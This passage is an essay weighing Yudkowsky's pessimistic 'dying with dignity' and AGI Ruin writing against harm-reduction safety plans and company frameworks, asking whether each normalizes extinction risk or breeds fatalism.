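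But he did say what he would accept, and he had the same reason as many harm reducers. Later in the list, he argues that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more groups could too. If everyone else's AGI is almost certain to kill everyone, one with an even chance of not doing so is a vast improvement. Someone who expected a 0.5% chance of survival without this AGI should accept it, but they should refuse if a halt offered a 60% chance. In June 2022, Yudkowsky saw no such halt available. His willingness to accept the AGI depended on the belief that someone else would build a worse one, which is also the main argument for Plan C.

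Yudkowsky's claim that the rest would be easy matters because people who had got the risk down to 50% would be under enormous pressure to go ahead. In log-odds, going from a 0.1% to a 50% chance of success takes about 10 bits, and going from 50% to 95% takes another 4.2. If every bit took the same effort, almost a third of the work would remain at 50%, so he must think the last few bits take much less.

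Soares has given a reason to think so. He compares the problem to finding a randomized computing circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can probably improve a great deal without much trouble. The standard method is to run the circuit repeatedly and take the majority answer, but getting from 51% to 95% accuracy this way takes nearly 7,000 independent runs. Nobody can run a possibly lethal AGI 7,000 times, and Yudkowsky insists in *AGI Ruin* that humanity gets no second try after a fatal failure. The comparison therefore doesn't supply a way to reduce the risk, though there may be other ways to do so.

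Soares makes the comparison while explaining what he means by "safe". Following Yudkowsky, he is willing to use the word for an AGI with at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. One reader was appalled and asked whether he would really be happy to release such an AGI. Others explained that he was describing a milestone on the way to much lower risk. Soares also complains that the word "safety" misleads people, but his definition makes that problem much worse, because "safe" is a much worse name for this level of risk than "responsible scaling" is for a 1% risk of extinction.

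### Getting used to defeat

Harm-reduction plans could lead people to stop resisting a danger by making it seem tolerable, and the 2022 post could do so by convincing them that nothing can prevent it. Yudkowsky says at the top that survival is unattainable and further down that the problem isn't primarily social or political. Readers who believed him might be horrified but would have little reason to write to a legislator.

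Some readers had said the post was bad for morale, and after *AGI Ruin* a few described a more specific effect. One told Yudkowsky that when he dismissed other people's attempts as ineffective and distracting, they stopped proposing plans because they concluded they couldn't think properly about the problem. Another thought LessWrong had become noticeably more hostile since the "dignity" post. A mathematics student moving into alignment research had written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* but kept it private, mainly because turning it into a proper post would take work, but also for fear of looking like a newcomer with a shallow understanding.

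These accounts suggest that the field lost some ideas because of Yudkowsky's writing. But the readers complained about his scorn at least as much as about his pessimism, and an equally scornful optimist might have silenced them too.

Others reacted with anger. After a violent attack on a chief executive, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* linked the attacker's motives to "doomer" writing. It suggested that the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. We can infer almost nothing about ordinary readers from one attacker, but this one had clearly not become resigned to defeat.

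Yudkowsky's advice to stay calm could also delay people's response to danger. Grace (2021) describes his view that people often fail to act on a danger because they fear being judged for looking afraid, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger. Grace thinks people do act on uncertain dangers, but allows that shame about fear may make the public slower than it should be. In 2022 Yudkowsky told readers to have their breakdowns in private. If many people followed that advice and also stopped mentioning the danger, each would see fewer signs that others were worried. But he also wanted them to speak plainly, which people can do without breaking down in public.

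Alfour's success with British lawmakers doesn't settle whether fatalism does harm. ControlAI tells politicians that AI could cause extinction and asks them for binding regulation, which gives them something to do about the danger. The 2022 post described the danger and suggested an attitude toward it, but gave readers very little hope that any action would work. A warning that comes with a remedy could motivate people even if a warning without one made them feel helpless.

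### What both camps can answer

The pessimists can reply that measuring progress doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. People can weigh themselves every morning without deciding that their weight is healthy. Similarly, someone can count a rise in the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% as one bit of progress and still think that nobody should build the machine. This is a good answer, but anyone who reports bits should also report the chance of survival, so that readers can see how much danger remains.

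Proponents of dying with dignity can also say that they never call the expected outcome a success. Yudkowsky calls it dying and considers it undignified to pretend that humanity is less doomed than it is, which is hard to read as a signal that the risk is tolerable. One awkward exception is his line in *AGI Ruin* that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". By that standard, alignment would count as solved even if an AI killed seven billion people. He doesn't expect even that outcome, but his wording shows how far a bleak forecast can lower a person's standard for success.

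The pessimists' best defence is MIRI's campaign for a halt. MIRI now writes that human extinction is the default outcome if governments don't intervene to halt AI development. It calls the danger unacceptable and demands coordination to end it, which is what Dickens asks of the companies. The campaign defends the pessimists' recent work much better than it defends the 2022 post, in which Yudkowsky expected restraint by careful companies to achieve almost nothing.

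Harm reducers can answer that they, too, call the risk unacceptable. Hobbhahn called his own suggestions insufficient. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he asked companies to publish detailed plans that governments, academics and civil society could criticize. He also wanted a company's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for it. He thought employees should know if their leaders were willing to take much more risk than the average employee. A plan published to invite criticism could increase resistance. Collman and colleagues could criticize the frameworks only because the companies had published them.

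However, Hobbhahn's clearest statement on the subject is only that leaving out one of his essential safeguards "clearly exceeds the risk threshold I'm willing to take". He didn't estimate the remaining danger once a company had done everything on his list, or say whether it would be acceptable. Alexander comes closer to what Dickens wants, because he puts a global pause first and treats Plan C as a fallback.

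### Where the objection succeeds

The objection is strongest against the companies' own frameworks. The companies impose the risk themselves, state no numerical limit, and can rewrite their promises. Anthropic once committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed this commitment from its framework, and in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Any official who had relied on those commitments instead of pressing for a law would then have had neither the commitments nor a law. But it remains unproven that the frameworks have reduced humanity's safety more than they have increased it.

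The objection mostly fails against Hobbhahn's plan. He tells readers that the plan is inadequate and asks for a better one, so they have little reason to feel reassured. A company could still copy his safeguards and leave out his doubts. He could make that harder by estimating the remaining risk, though a company could leave out the estimate too.

Yudkowsky's unit of measurement doesn't itself normalize risk, since people can use it without accepting any level of risk. The *AGI Ruin* passage is a bigger problem for him because it shows that he would take a dreadful gamble if he believed the alternative was worse, though not that he considers a 50% risk acceptable in general. He therefore can't condemn harm reducers merely for reasoning the same way. He has to show that their gamble is worse than they think, or that a halt is a real alternative.

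The charge of fatalism is fair against the April 2022 post. Yudkowsky told people that they couldn't survive and gave them little to do that might change that, and at least some of them seem to have lost heart or gone quiet. There is too little evidence to tell whether they outnumbered the people he moved to act. The halt campaign largely escapes the charge, as long as MIRI keeps telling people that a treaty could work and what they can do to get one.
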